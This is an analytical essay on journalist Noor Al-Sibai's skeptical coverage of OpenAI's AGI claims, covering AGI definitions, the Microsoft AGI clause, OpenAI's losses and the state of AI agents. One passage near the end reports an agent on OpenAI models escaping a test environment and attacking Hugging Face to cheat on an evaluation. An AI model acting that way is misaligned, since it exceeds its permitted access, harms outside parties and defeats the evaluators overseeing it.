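# Noor Al-Sibai's skeptical coverage of Sam Altman's and OpenAI's claims about AGI and superintelligence

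## Who Noor Al-Sibai is and what OpenAI means by AGI

Noor Al-Sibai is an American journalist who covered OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for the technology news site Futurism from 2022 until at least mid-2025. Much of her coverage concerns predictions by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Al-Sibai doubts these predictions, usually in a joking tone, and often explains them by saying that OpenAI needs enormous amounts of money and computing power and that talk of AGI helps it get both. This explanation is hard to test, partly because OpenAI and Altman have used "AGI" in several different ways.

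Al-Sibai is a senior staff writer at Futurism. In her biography there, she calls herself "a committed generalist" drawn to the narratives underneath technological, scientific and medical progress. She covers AI's effect on media and society, NASA and private space companies, and the pharmaceutical industry, particularly the spread of weight-loss and diabetes drugs such as Ozempic. She previously worked for Media Matters, Truthdig, Raw Story and Bustle, and in 2024 she published *Myspace Scene Queens*, a book in a series about internet history. Her background is in media and culture reporting, which probably explains why her OpenAI pieces are mostly about how Altman talks, with little on how the models work.

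Her earliest known article on OpenAI dates from 10 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. In it she reported a tweet by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggesting that the largest neural networks (the software behind modern AI) might be "slightly conscious". The date comes from Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Be “Slightly Conscious”?* (2022), a commentary that quoted her at some length. It fits with her own follow-up, *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious*, where she says she had covered the tweet the day before.

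The end of her OpenAI coverage is harder to date. In mid-2025 she reported that OpenAI was giving its staff a week off while Meta tried to hire them away. Her article on the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to be later, because it appears above several of her pieces on Meta's AI push in Futurism's list of stories about superintelligence. By late October 2025, four of her colleagues had written the sixteen newest stories on Futurism's OpenAI page. Colleagues also wrote the site's bigger OpenAI stories of 2026. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covered a slowdown over security and alignment concerns, and *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) covered Altman's unpopularity.

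It is unclear whether Al-Sibai still writes for Futurism. Her biography is in the present tense, and the masthead in Futurism's *About Us* includes her name. But the masthead looks old, because it still lists Frank Landymore, now one of the site's most frequent writers on OpenAI, as a contributor. She may have left or moved to her other subjects.

### A few hundred words on someone else's news

*Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, from January 2025, is a typical Al-Sibai piece of a little over 300 words. Its kicker, the line above the headline, is "AGI-memnon", a pun on Agamemnon. In a quotation below the headline, Altman admits that all this sounds like science fiction. The article covers a post on Altman's personal blog. Al-Sibai quotes the post's main sentence, recalls two earlier descriptions of AGI from OpenAI and Altman, and remarks that the announcement suits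 a company seeking more money and computing power. She then allows that OpenAI might reach human-level AI by building enough data centers, or might stall, and ends with Altman's words.

Her other pieces follow nearly the same pattern. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, her article on Bostrom, is about twice as long and draws on his interview with a London newspaper. The 2022 follow-up on Sutskever gathers other researchers' angry replies. In each case, Al-Sibai selects material from other people's interviews or statements, adds context and expresses doubt.

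Some of that doubt follows from Futurism's editorial policy. Its *Editorial Standards* commits writers to checking claims they take from other outlets and qualifying any they print but can't check. Writers can't check a chief executive's prediction about next year's technology on the day he posts it, and a 300-word item has room for little more than a skeptical sentence or two to qualify it.

Other writers share Al-Sibai's tone. Futurism promises its readers a "gimlet-eyed perspective", and its writers often mock Altman. Victor Tangermann wrote *Sam Altman Seems to Imply That OpenAI Is Building God*, and more recently Landymore (2026) mocked a new boast in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*. Other sites mock him too. Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* made fun of Altman's "cute new name" for the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI progress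 runs away from human control.

Futurism's coverage of Bostrom comes closest to a controlled comparison, because two of its writers wrote about him. Al-Sibai's article ran under the kicker "Philosopher's Groan". Jon Christian, the site's executive editor, returned to Bostrom in May 2026 with *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, under the kicker "Matrix Math" and with another joke below the headline. Both articles begin with Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, and without the bylines it would be hard to tell the openings apart. One reason for the likeness is that Christian, according to his Futurism biography, edits the site, assigns stories, and often works on pieces that carry his colleagues' names. A pun in a headline, or even the choice of target, is therefore weak evidence about Al-Sibai in particular. Repeated doubts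 in the body of articles under her own name are better evidence, especially when they recur over several years.

Al-Sibai's articles are good evidence of her tone, of what she thinks deserves a reader's attention, and of which claims she distrusts. They don't amount to a theory of AI, and she doesn't present them as one. Her definition of AGI varies between articles. In 2022 she explained it as AI operating "at a human or superhuman level". In January 2025 she used OpenAI's own definition, which concerns paid work. In the Bostrom piece, AGI is the point at which AI systems become as intelligent as humans. Each definition is adequate for a short news item, but they describe different thresholds, and she doesn't pick one that a future system could pass or fail. The Bostrom article also has a line about AGI "as we approach it", which could be her own view or a loose paraphrase of his.

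Writers with firmer theories have sometimes cited her reporting. Mind Matters quoted her on Sutskever while arguing that much of human consciousness is non-computable, meaning that no program could reproduce it. In the passages it quoted, Al-Sibai pointed out a strange claim and the odd history of the company it came from, but she made no such argument about consciousness.

### What would count as AGI

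OpenAI's official definition of AGI comes from its 2018 charter, a statement of principles. EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia, quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the everyday sense of AGI in that the system has to beat people, not just equal them, and work largely on its own. It is looser in that the system needn't be conscious, think as humans do, or be any good at things nobody pays for. The wording is also ambiguous, since "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and "humans" could mean the average worker or the best one.

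Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, which is a higher bar than AGI. OpenAI has at times set the bar even higher. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, reports that the company has talked about a system more intelligent than all humans combined.

In 2023, Altman also called AGI "magic intelligence in the sky", a phrase journalists understandably enjoyed. It's useless as a definition because no test could show whether a system is magic. It also suggests something much grander than the charter does, closer to an oracle than to a very good employee.

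In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale with five levels. Goldman went through them in *Fortune*:

- Level 1: chatbots that hold a conversation.
- Level 2: "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
- Level 3: agents, which take actions.
- Level 4: systems that can help with inventions.
- Level 5: systems that can do the work of an entire organization.

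OpenAI's executives reportedly put the company at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Goldman complained that AGI appears nowhere on the list. It might be Level 5, Level 4, or some Level 6 that nobody had mentioned, and she suspected that the vagueness was deliberate. Google DeepMind, OpenAI's rival, had published a different scale the year before, with five levels: "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". Its researchers held that no AI had yet got past "emerging".

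Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. Suppose a company releases an AI that does nearly all office work better than most professionals and can work for days without supervision, but can't control a robot well enough to cook a meal, fix a roof or wash a patient.

The system would probably count as AGI by Al-Sibai's gloss in the Bostrom piece, since most people would call it as intelligent as a human. Under the charter, the answer depends on whether one counts jobs or wages. The system wouldn't qualify by number of jobs, because a large share of the world's workers farm, build, cook, drive or look after other people, but it might qualify by wages in a rich country, where office work pays well. On the five-level scale it is at least at Level 3, and perhaps at Level 5 if many copies could run a firm together, but OpenAI attached the word AGI to neither level. It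 isn't superintelligence, because doing better than most professionals is a long way from surpassing the best person in nearly every field. Altman's phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" is too vague to apply to the system.

So two people could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether AGI exists. This makes it easy for an executive to announce that AGI is close and for a skeptic to reply that the definition has changed, which is sometimes true. Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* reported Altman's guess that AGI would come sooner than most people expect and matter much less. OpenAI had earlier promised that AGI could "elevate humanity", so the AGI Altman described is presumably more modest.

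Altman's statements in 2026 have been bolder, but they don't settle the question either. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), Altman believes the singularity has arrived. In November 2026 Landymore reported Altman's claim that AI models are now smarter than top scientists. Even if that claim is true, people could still be doing most of the world's paid work, in which case the models would fall short of the charter's definition of AGI.

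### A nonprofit with a business inside it

Altman, Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019, training large models had become too expensive to fund with donations, so the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. The nonprofit's board kept control. A restructuring in 2025 turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI (2026) still describes the company as governed by the nonprofit and its original charter.

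OpenAI planned to build advanced AI from the start. When it launched in 2015, its founders gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity. Al-Sibai got this wrong in her first piece on Sutskever, where she wrote that OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant specifically to curb the existential risks of sentient machines and then, "in an eyebrow-raising twist", started trying to build powerful AI itself. OpenAI did change how it was funded. It had described itself as free of any need for financial returns, but later took on investors who expected them. Al-Sibai's later and better criticism rests on that change.

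The two-part structure also gave the definition of AGI commercial consequences. Under the terms Goldman described in 2024, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was licensed to use only technology from before that point. Declaring AGI would therefore have cut Microsoft off from whatever OpenAI built next, and Altman was one of the board members who would have made that decision.

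## How she reports claims that advanced AI has arrived or is near

Al-Sibai's doubts about OpenAI are easiest to judge when she gave a specific reason for doubting a specific claim by someone at the company. In 2022 Sutskever suggested that AI was already slightly conscious, in September 2024 Altman gave a rough date for superintelligence, and that December an OpenAI employee claimed that AGI already existed. She was right to doubt all three claims, but some of her reasons were much better than others, and she got an important fact wrong in the December article.

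### "Slightly conscious"

On 9 February 2022, Sutskever wrote on Twitter that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". He didn't name a particular system, offer evidence, or explain what he meant by "conscious", which usually means having experiences of some kind.

Al-Sibai's report came out the next day. In the paragraphs that Mind Matters reprinted, she wrote that this was apparently the first time Sutskever had claimed that machine consciousness had arrived. She also described his long interest in AGI, including his prediction in the documentary *iHuman* that AGI would solve all of today's problems and his warning that it could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". This background could easily have led a reader new to the topic to think that AGI and consciousness were the same. AGI concerns what a system can do, while consciousness concerns whether it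 experiences anything, and a system could in principle have either without the other.

Her follow-up, a day later, consists mostly of angry or sarcastic replies. Valentino Zocca, a deep learning expert and vice president at Citi, insisted that AI "is NOT conscious". Jürgen Geuter, a writer on technology and society, suggested that the post was just a sales pitch for a startup running very simple statistics. Al-Sibai later gave a similar explanation, in her own voice, for OpenAI's talk of AGI.

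Leon Derczynski, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, replied that it was more reasonable to believe in a teapot orbiting the Sun than in Sutskever's claim. Bertrand Russell used the teapot, whose existence nobody can disprove, to argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim. Derczynski added that Sutskever's claim was weaker than the one about the teapot, since "we have good definitions of teapots".

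Al-Sibai sided with the critics. Her own reason was that most people who work on AI thought conscious machines were many years away, if they were possible at all. She cited no survey, but this was probably a fair description of opinion in 2022. Even Altman, who defended Sutskever, said he didn't expect GPT-3 or the then unreleased GPT-4 to be conscious "in any way we use the word".

Expert opinion has since become less settled. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) argued that no one really knows whether AI systems are conscious and that the case for dismissing the possibility is getting weaker. In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that AI is conscious, according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. None of this shows that the networks of 2022 were slightly conscious, but Al-Sibai's word for Sutskever's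 claim, "outlandishness", now looks too strong. It would have been safer to say that he had given no reason to believe it.

In a third article on the affair, Futurism quoted a more cautious observer, the MIT computer scientist Tamay Besiroglu, who wasn't sure that any model was conscious but doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between "not conscious" and "maybe slightly conscious".

Near the top of her follow-up, Al-Sibai quoted a different complaint from Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney. Walsh said that whenever someone airs such speculation, "it takes months of effort to get the conversation back" to AI's more realistic opportunities and threats. He was presumably annoyed with Sutskever, but journalists also publicize a claim when they report it, even if they make fun of it.

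There is some evidence that Al-Sibai's coverage had this effect. SlashGear's *Scientists Just Gave An Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence* repeated the claim "according to Futurism", although Sutskever's post contained no warning. Mind Matters quoted her report in 2023 and said Sutskever had tweeted "this week", though he had tweeted about twenty months earlier.

The claim also got stronger as it spread. Sutskever had written "may be" and "slightly". Al-Sibai's first headline, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Says Advanced AI May Already Be Conscious*, kept "may" but dropped "slightly". The headline of her follow-up, about a "Claim That AI Is Already Conscious", dropped both. An editor may have written the headlines, but Al-Sibai wrote the sentence about machine consciousness having arrived.

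In her defense, the follow-up gave readers the critics' objections along with the claim, which Sutskever's post alone would not have done. SlashGear also reported the backlash. An editorial from the time, Last Week in AI's *Neural nets are not "slightly conscious"*, listed her first headline among several that had publicized the idea, but credited most of the articles with quoting researchers who rejected it. The editorial mainly blamed prominent researchers who tweet carelessly, and observed that the experts' rebuttals had drawn even more attention to the post.

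This seems like a good defense of the follow-up but a weaker one of the original report. A strange remark by OpenAI's chief scientist was news, and Futurism couldn't have made it disappear by ignoring it. But Al-Sibai could have kept the word "slightly", and she could have put the claim and the objections in the same article by waiting a day.

### A few thousand days

On 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay on his personal website: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there.

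Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Invents Bizarre New Unit of Time*, treated this as a way of avoiding a date. The kicker was "A Keleven", after the imaginary number that an accountant in the sitcom *The Office* uses to make his books balance. She looked up "few" on Dictionary.com, gave its range as two to eight, and concluded that Altman could mean anything from 2,000 to 8,000 days, or "between five and 21 years". The upper figure should be nearly 22. Counting from the day of the essay gives these dates:

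| Days | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.5 | March 2030 |
| 3,000 | 8.2 | December 2032 |
| 4,000 | 11.0 | September 2035 |
| 8,000 | 21.9 | August 2046 |

Al-Sibai noted that "a few" generally means two, three or four, which would give the forecast a range of five and a half years, ending in September 2035. That is vague, but not unusually so for a forecast about a technology that didn't exist yet. The range she gave is more than sixteen years wide, which makes the forecast look almost meaningless.

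Other writers thought a few thousand days was alarmingly soon. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away* (Morris, 2024) presented the essay as a prediction that AI could pass humans sooner than many people expect. Wheeler (2024), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, called the period "the blink of an eye in technology time". Wheeler wrote that roughly 2,000 days had passed since OpenAI introduced its first large language model, GPT-1, in June 2018, though the exact figure was closer to 2,300. This comparison is more informative than the dictionary because it shows how much OpenAI had already done in a period of about that length.

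A bigger problem with Altman's forecast is the hedging, which Al-Sibai noticed but didn't pursue. Altman said only that superintelligence was *possible* within the period and that it could take longer, so his forecast can't be proved wrong, even if superintelligence hasn't arrived by August 2046.

It is too early to score the prediction. By early December 2026 only about 800 days had passed, and even the earliest date in the table was more than three years away. In September 2025 Altman gave a clearer deadline, telling the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there weren't "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). That criterion is still loose, since chess programs have for decades done things that people can't.

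Al-Sibai also objected to Altman's explanation of AI's progress. Altman credited deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and called it an algorithm that could "really, truly learn any distribution of data". A distribution is a pattern in what tends to occur together, such as which words usually follow which in English. Altman wrote that, to a "shocking degree of precision", the method gets better at helping people solve hard problems as it gets more data and computing power. Al-Sibai replied that he was "speaking overbroadly if not incorrectly", since large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were still known for making things up.

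This only partly answers Altman, whose claim was about a trend. A model can get steadily better and still produce falsehoods. It could even learn the patterns of human writing perfectly and still do so, because people write plenty of falsehoods.

Her criticism that the claim was too broad was better supported. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can represent almost any pattern, but not that training on a limited amount of data will find it. She also left out the boldest part of the sentence in *The Intelligence Age*, where Altman added in parentheses that the algorithm learns the underlying "rules" behind the data. Learning the rules is much harder than learning the patterns, and critics disputed that language models do it.

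She only mocked Altman's grander promises. He had written in an essay that "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics" would eventually become commonplace. Al-Sibai called the essay a "slightly manic new screed" and wondered whether he was high. She didn't explain why any of these things was unlikely, though she could have. Fixing the climate, for example, depends on governments and on who pays, as well as on inventions. And all of physics can be discovered only once, so it's hard to see how that could become commonplace.

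Al-Sibai's coverage mocks Mark Zuckerberg as well as Altman. Her article on Zuckerberg's claim that Meta was seeing signs of AI improving itself, which appears in Futurism's list on superintelligence, ran with a line about his "ludicrously expensive quest".

Al-Sibai also left out the less optimistic parts of Altman's essay. He expected disruption to the labor market and wrote that the story would "not be an entirely positive" one (SiliconANGLE, 2024). SiliconANGLE also reported that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, marked up the essay with corrections and called it a sales pitch. Al-Sibai's article on the essay doesn't make that argument or mention investors or money, although by January 2025 she was describing Altman's latest post as one more in a "steady drip of AGI investment pitches".

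### Better than most humans at most tasks

In December 2024, a few days after the full release of OpenAI's o1 model, Vahid Kazemi, a member of the company's technical staff, wrote on X that in his opinion OpenAI had "already achieved AGI" and that o1 made this even clearer. He conceded that the company's AI was not "better than any human at any task", but said it was "better than most humans at most tasks".

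In *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, Al-Sibai explained that Kazemi was claiming the AI could attempt a wider variety of tasks than any human could, however dubious the results, not that it could outperform an expert at a given task. She wrote that critics would call this a "convenient and unconventional definition of AGI".

Kazemi claimed more than this, since "better than most humans" refers to quality as well as breadth. But Al-Sibai was right that the definition was convenient, because most people have never learned to do most tasks. An AI that translates Portuguese badly is still better at it than most humans, who don't speak Portuguese. Someone who needs a contract translated will compare the AI with a translator. OpenAI's charter sets this higher standard, because it refers to economically valuable work, and the people who do such work have usually learned how.

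"Unconventional" is harder to defend, because definitions of AGI as roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks are common, and Al-Sibai had used a similar one herself in 2022. Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and skepticism, granted in *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) that Kazemi's claim was "somewhat reasonable" if AGI means being better than most humans at most tasks.

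Novella still didn't think language models were AGI. He argued that they recombine what humans have produced, lack true understanding and are "brittle", meaning they fail easily when pushed past their limits. He suggested thinking of them as narrow AI with many purposes, but acknowledged that he could be wrong and that AGI might be close.

Al-Sibai proposed a more practical test. She wrote that no one had yet seen an AI that could compete with human workers for jobs "in any serious and general way", and that if that happened, "the Kazemis of the world will have earned our attention". This is the closest she came to saying what would change her mind. Her test is easier to settle than Novella's question of whether a machine truly understands anything, because people can observe whether employers use AI in place of staff.

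Her test is still loose. She didn't say how many occupations count as "general", or whether they have to include physical work. Employers might also be slow to adopt a capable system because of cost, law or habit, so the labor market could lag well behind the technology. The test is also easier to pass than the charter's definition, because competing with workers doesn't require outperforming them. Al-Sibai may have intended this, since she promised claims like Kazemi's only a hearing if an AI passed, not agreement that AGI had arrived.

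Her skepticism about o1 holds up, because Altman didn't consider even the more capable GPT-5 to be AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he called it a "significant step" toward AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Windows Central reported his explanation of why it still fell short.

She was less careful about how o1 worked. Kazemi had argued that there is "nothing that can't be learned with examples", and Al-Sibai took this to reflect OpenAI's general belief in scaling, the idea that adding more data and processing power to existing systems will eventually produce human-level intelligence. OpenAI did believe in scaling, but o1 was an odd example of it. The company had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model to reason at length before answering. Al-Sibai didn't report this change in method, which was the main news about o1.

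### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Near the end of the Kazemi article, Al-Sibai wrote that news had just broken that OpenAI "had removed" AGI from the terms of its deal with Microsoft, and that the business implications of Kazemi's claim were therefore unclear. OpenAI had not removed it, and the news was a *Financial Times* report of 6 December 2024 about a possible removal. Reuters' *OpenAI aims to attract more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024) summarized the report, saying OpenAI was "in discussions" to remove the clause. Verdict, also working from the *Financial Times*, added that the board had made no final decision.

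The clause, which would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI reached AGI, stayed in the contract for more than another year. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traced it to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Later in December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had given AGI a financial definition. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, neither Kazemi's opinion of o1 nor the number of tasks the model could do affected the contract.

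By mid-2025 the clause had become a source of conflict. Windows Central described a report that OpenAI might declare AGI early, citing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, and so free itself from Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies agreed on new terms that made an early declaration much less attractive. According to OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI could still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if they hadn't already expired in 2030.

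The companies dropped these triggers on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that, under the amended agreement, its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft would have a non-exclusive license through 2032. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, more than sixteen months after Al-Sibai had reported its removal.

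Her mistake matters because the clause complicates the idea that OpenAI gains financially from talk of AGI. In December 2024, promising that AGI was near could help OpenAI raise money, but formally declaring that it had arrived risked cutting off Microsoft, the company's largest backer. An employee's claim that AGI already existed would therefore have done little to persuade Microsoft to invest. Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted to remove the clause to unlock future investment.

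## Her argument that AGI claims are pitches to investors, and how it has fared

Al-Sibai made her main argument about OpenAI most plainly in a January 2025 article on *Reflections*, Altman's blog post looking back on two years of ChatGPT. Most of the post is about the company's growth and Altman's ouster in November 2023. Near the end, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He added that in 2025 the first AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies".

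Al-Sibai had about 300 words, so she hinted at most of her reasoning, which goes roughly as follows. Altman keeps announcing AGI in new forms. OpenAI needs ever more money and computing power, and the promise of AGI gives investors a reason to supply them. Experts disagree about whether AGI is near, and progress might stall. So readers should treat the post as another pitch.

Al-Sibai's conclusion is about why Altman wrote the post. She doubted that OpenAI was about to build AGI, but left open whether it would eventually "scale its way to true human-level intelligence" or "hit a wall". Later breakthroughs therefore don't refute her claim about his motives, and a stall wouldn't have proved it.

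She also reported the forecast about agents without disputing it, and she kept Altman's "may". Some outlets were less careful. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* turned the post into a prediction of AGI in 2025 and treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Al-Sibai added, however, that agents would "of course" replace human workers, which doesn't follow. A company can use agents for work that nobody was doing before, or to help its existing staff.

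### Was "Reflections" a pitch?

Altman doesn't ask for money in the post. He comes closest when he recalls that OpenAI's founders had no idea they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". Al-Sibai didn't quote this line, although it supports her reading better than anything she quoted.

A post that investors will read can work as a pitch without asking for anything, but so can almost anything the head of a fundraising company says in public, including true statements. A drug company, for example, profits from saying that its drug works even when it does. Altman's motive is a good reason to demand better evidence from him, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

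It doesn't show that he was insincere either. Someone who believed that more computing power would produce AGI would also try to raise a lot of money, so we would expect much the same blog post whether Al-Sibai's explanation or the sincere one is correct.

Altman's behavior later that month is more informative. When rumors spread on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he could have let them spread further. Instead, he wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", and told his followers to cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, added that many research problems remained unsolved.

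Altman's denial that OpenAI had AGI counts against the crudest version of the fundraising argument, in which he simply says whatever will excite investors, but not against much more than that. He didn't take back his claim to know how to build AGI. He also had a reason to lower expectations, because new models were on the way and customers who expected too much would be easy to disappoint.

### What other researchers thought

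Al-Sibai was right that experts disagreed, though she named none. In March 2025, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield 2025) reported that many researchers saw the companies' predictions as marketing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

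Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, explained the claims much as Al-Sibai did. He said businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought they also used warnings about AI's dangers to make the public depend on the companies.

The survey is weaker evidence against Altman than it looks because it asked about current approaches. A respondent could have doubted scaling and still expected a new method to produce AGI within a few years. OpenAI was already changing its methods with o1, which Brown called "a new scaling paradigm", according to Nolan.

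Barfield also quoted Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at Cambridge University and offered the best rival to Al-Sibai's explanation. He suggested that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies using them. If so, company staff would make bolder predictions than academics even if nobody was exaggerating. Al-Sibai didn't consider this possibility. It probably explains part of the gap, and it fits the fact that ordinary OpenAI employees such as Kazemi also made bold claims.

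### OpenAI's need for money

The claim that OpenAI needs enormous sums is the strongest part of her argument, and it has held up well. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier, but the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from about $2.50 in the second quarter.

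*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the quarter's operating loss at $13.5 billion, presumably before adjustments.

Revenue growth then stopped, at least for a while. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the year and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and the valuation it wanted.

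A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at that rate. Its executives still have good reason to keep investors hopeful, because the company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027.

### Did agents join the workforce?

Altman's forecast about agents was the most testable claim in "Reflections", and it failed for most kinds of work. Newport wrote in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, in January 2026, that agents had become very good at programming but that nothing comparable had appeared for other jobs. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, thought "the Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate name than the year of the agent.

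Customers seem to have agreed. According to The Information, ChatGPT Agent had four million weekly paying users around its launch in July 2025, or about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users. Within a few months, that number had fallen below one million. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

Some large companies did use agents. Fortune (2025) described one at the bank Capital One, which it said was among many businesses that had adopted the technology that year. Fortune (2025) reported that the consulting firm McKinsey had built an agent that cut the time to review project proposals from 20 days to two, although a person still had to check the results. But the same article cited the research firm Gartner's finding that half of the organizations planning large cuts to their customer service staff by 2027 were abandoning those plans.

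Altman had written only that the *first* agents *may* join the workforce, and coding agents arguably did. He also suggested they might materially change what companies produce, which went well beyond what happened outside software. His forecast was too optimistic, but Al-Sibai deserves little credit because she never said it would fail.

Agents improved a great deal in 2026. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's own research department, and Kahn (2026) reported them in September in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. By mid-August the department was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work, and the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work.

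These figures measure effort, and three days of an agent's effort could be worth more or less than three days of a person's. Agents also still needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Many new employees would also need help at some point in a half-day task, and OpenAI itself described the system as an "automated research intern".

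In December 2024 Al-Sibai wrote that no AI could yet compete with human workers "in any serious and general way". AI now competes seriously in programming and in parts of AI research. It is harder to show that it competes generally, since OpenAI's researchers work almost entirely on computers and know better than most people how to use agents. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter, according to Forlini, so companies evidently find the products useful, but we can't tell from sales figures whether they are using them to replace staff or to equip them.

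AI therefore hasn't passed her test as she worded it, since most of the world's jobs still have no serious AI competitor, but it is much closer than when she wrote. She said only that claims like Kazemi's would deserve attention once AI passed the test, and by late 2026 they clearly deserved it already.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Al-Sibai's remark that Altman kept finding new ways to announce AGI fits OpenAI in 2026 even better than it did in 2024. In The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, Greg Brockman, the company's president, says that its existing type of model will lead to AGI. In April he said he was "70 to 80% there" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*).

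In July, Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Fortune connected the remark with an incident the week before, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that besides escaping, an AI in a singularity would have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and these models were pursuing a task that people had given them. OpenAI was able to shut them down.

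Altman uses the word for something milder, a gradual change in which people stay in control and each new ability soon seems normal. That may well be happening, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman said of AGI, "I think we're there", but left others to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler noted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

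Brockman's claim was premature by the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns most paid work. Three days after the briefing, OpenAI published the figures showing how often its own researchers had to step in. Those figures predate Astra's release, and Astra may need less help, but Brockman gave no evidence that it could do most paid work.

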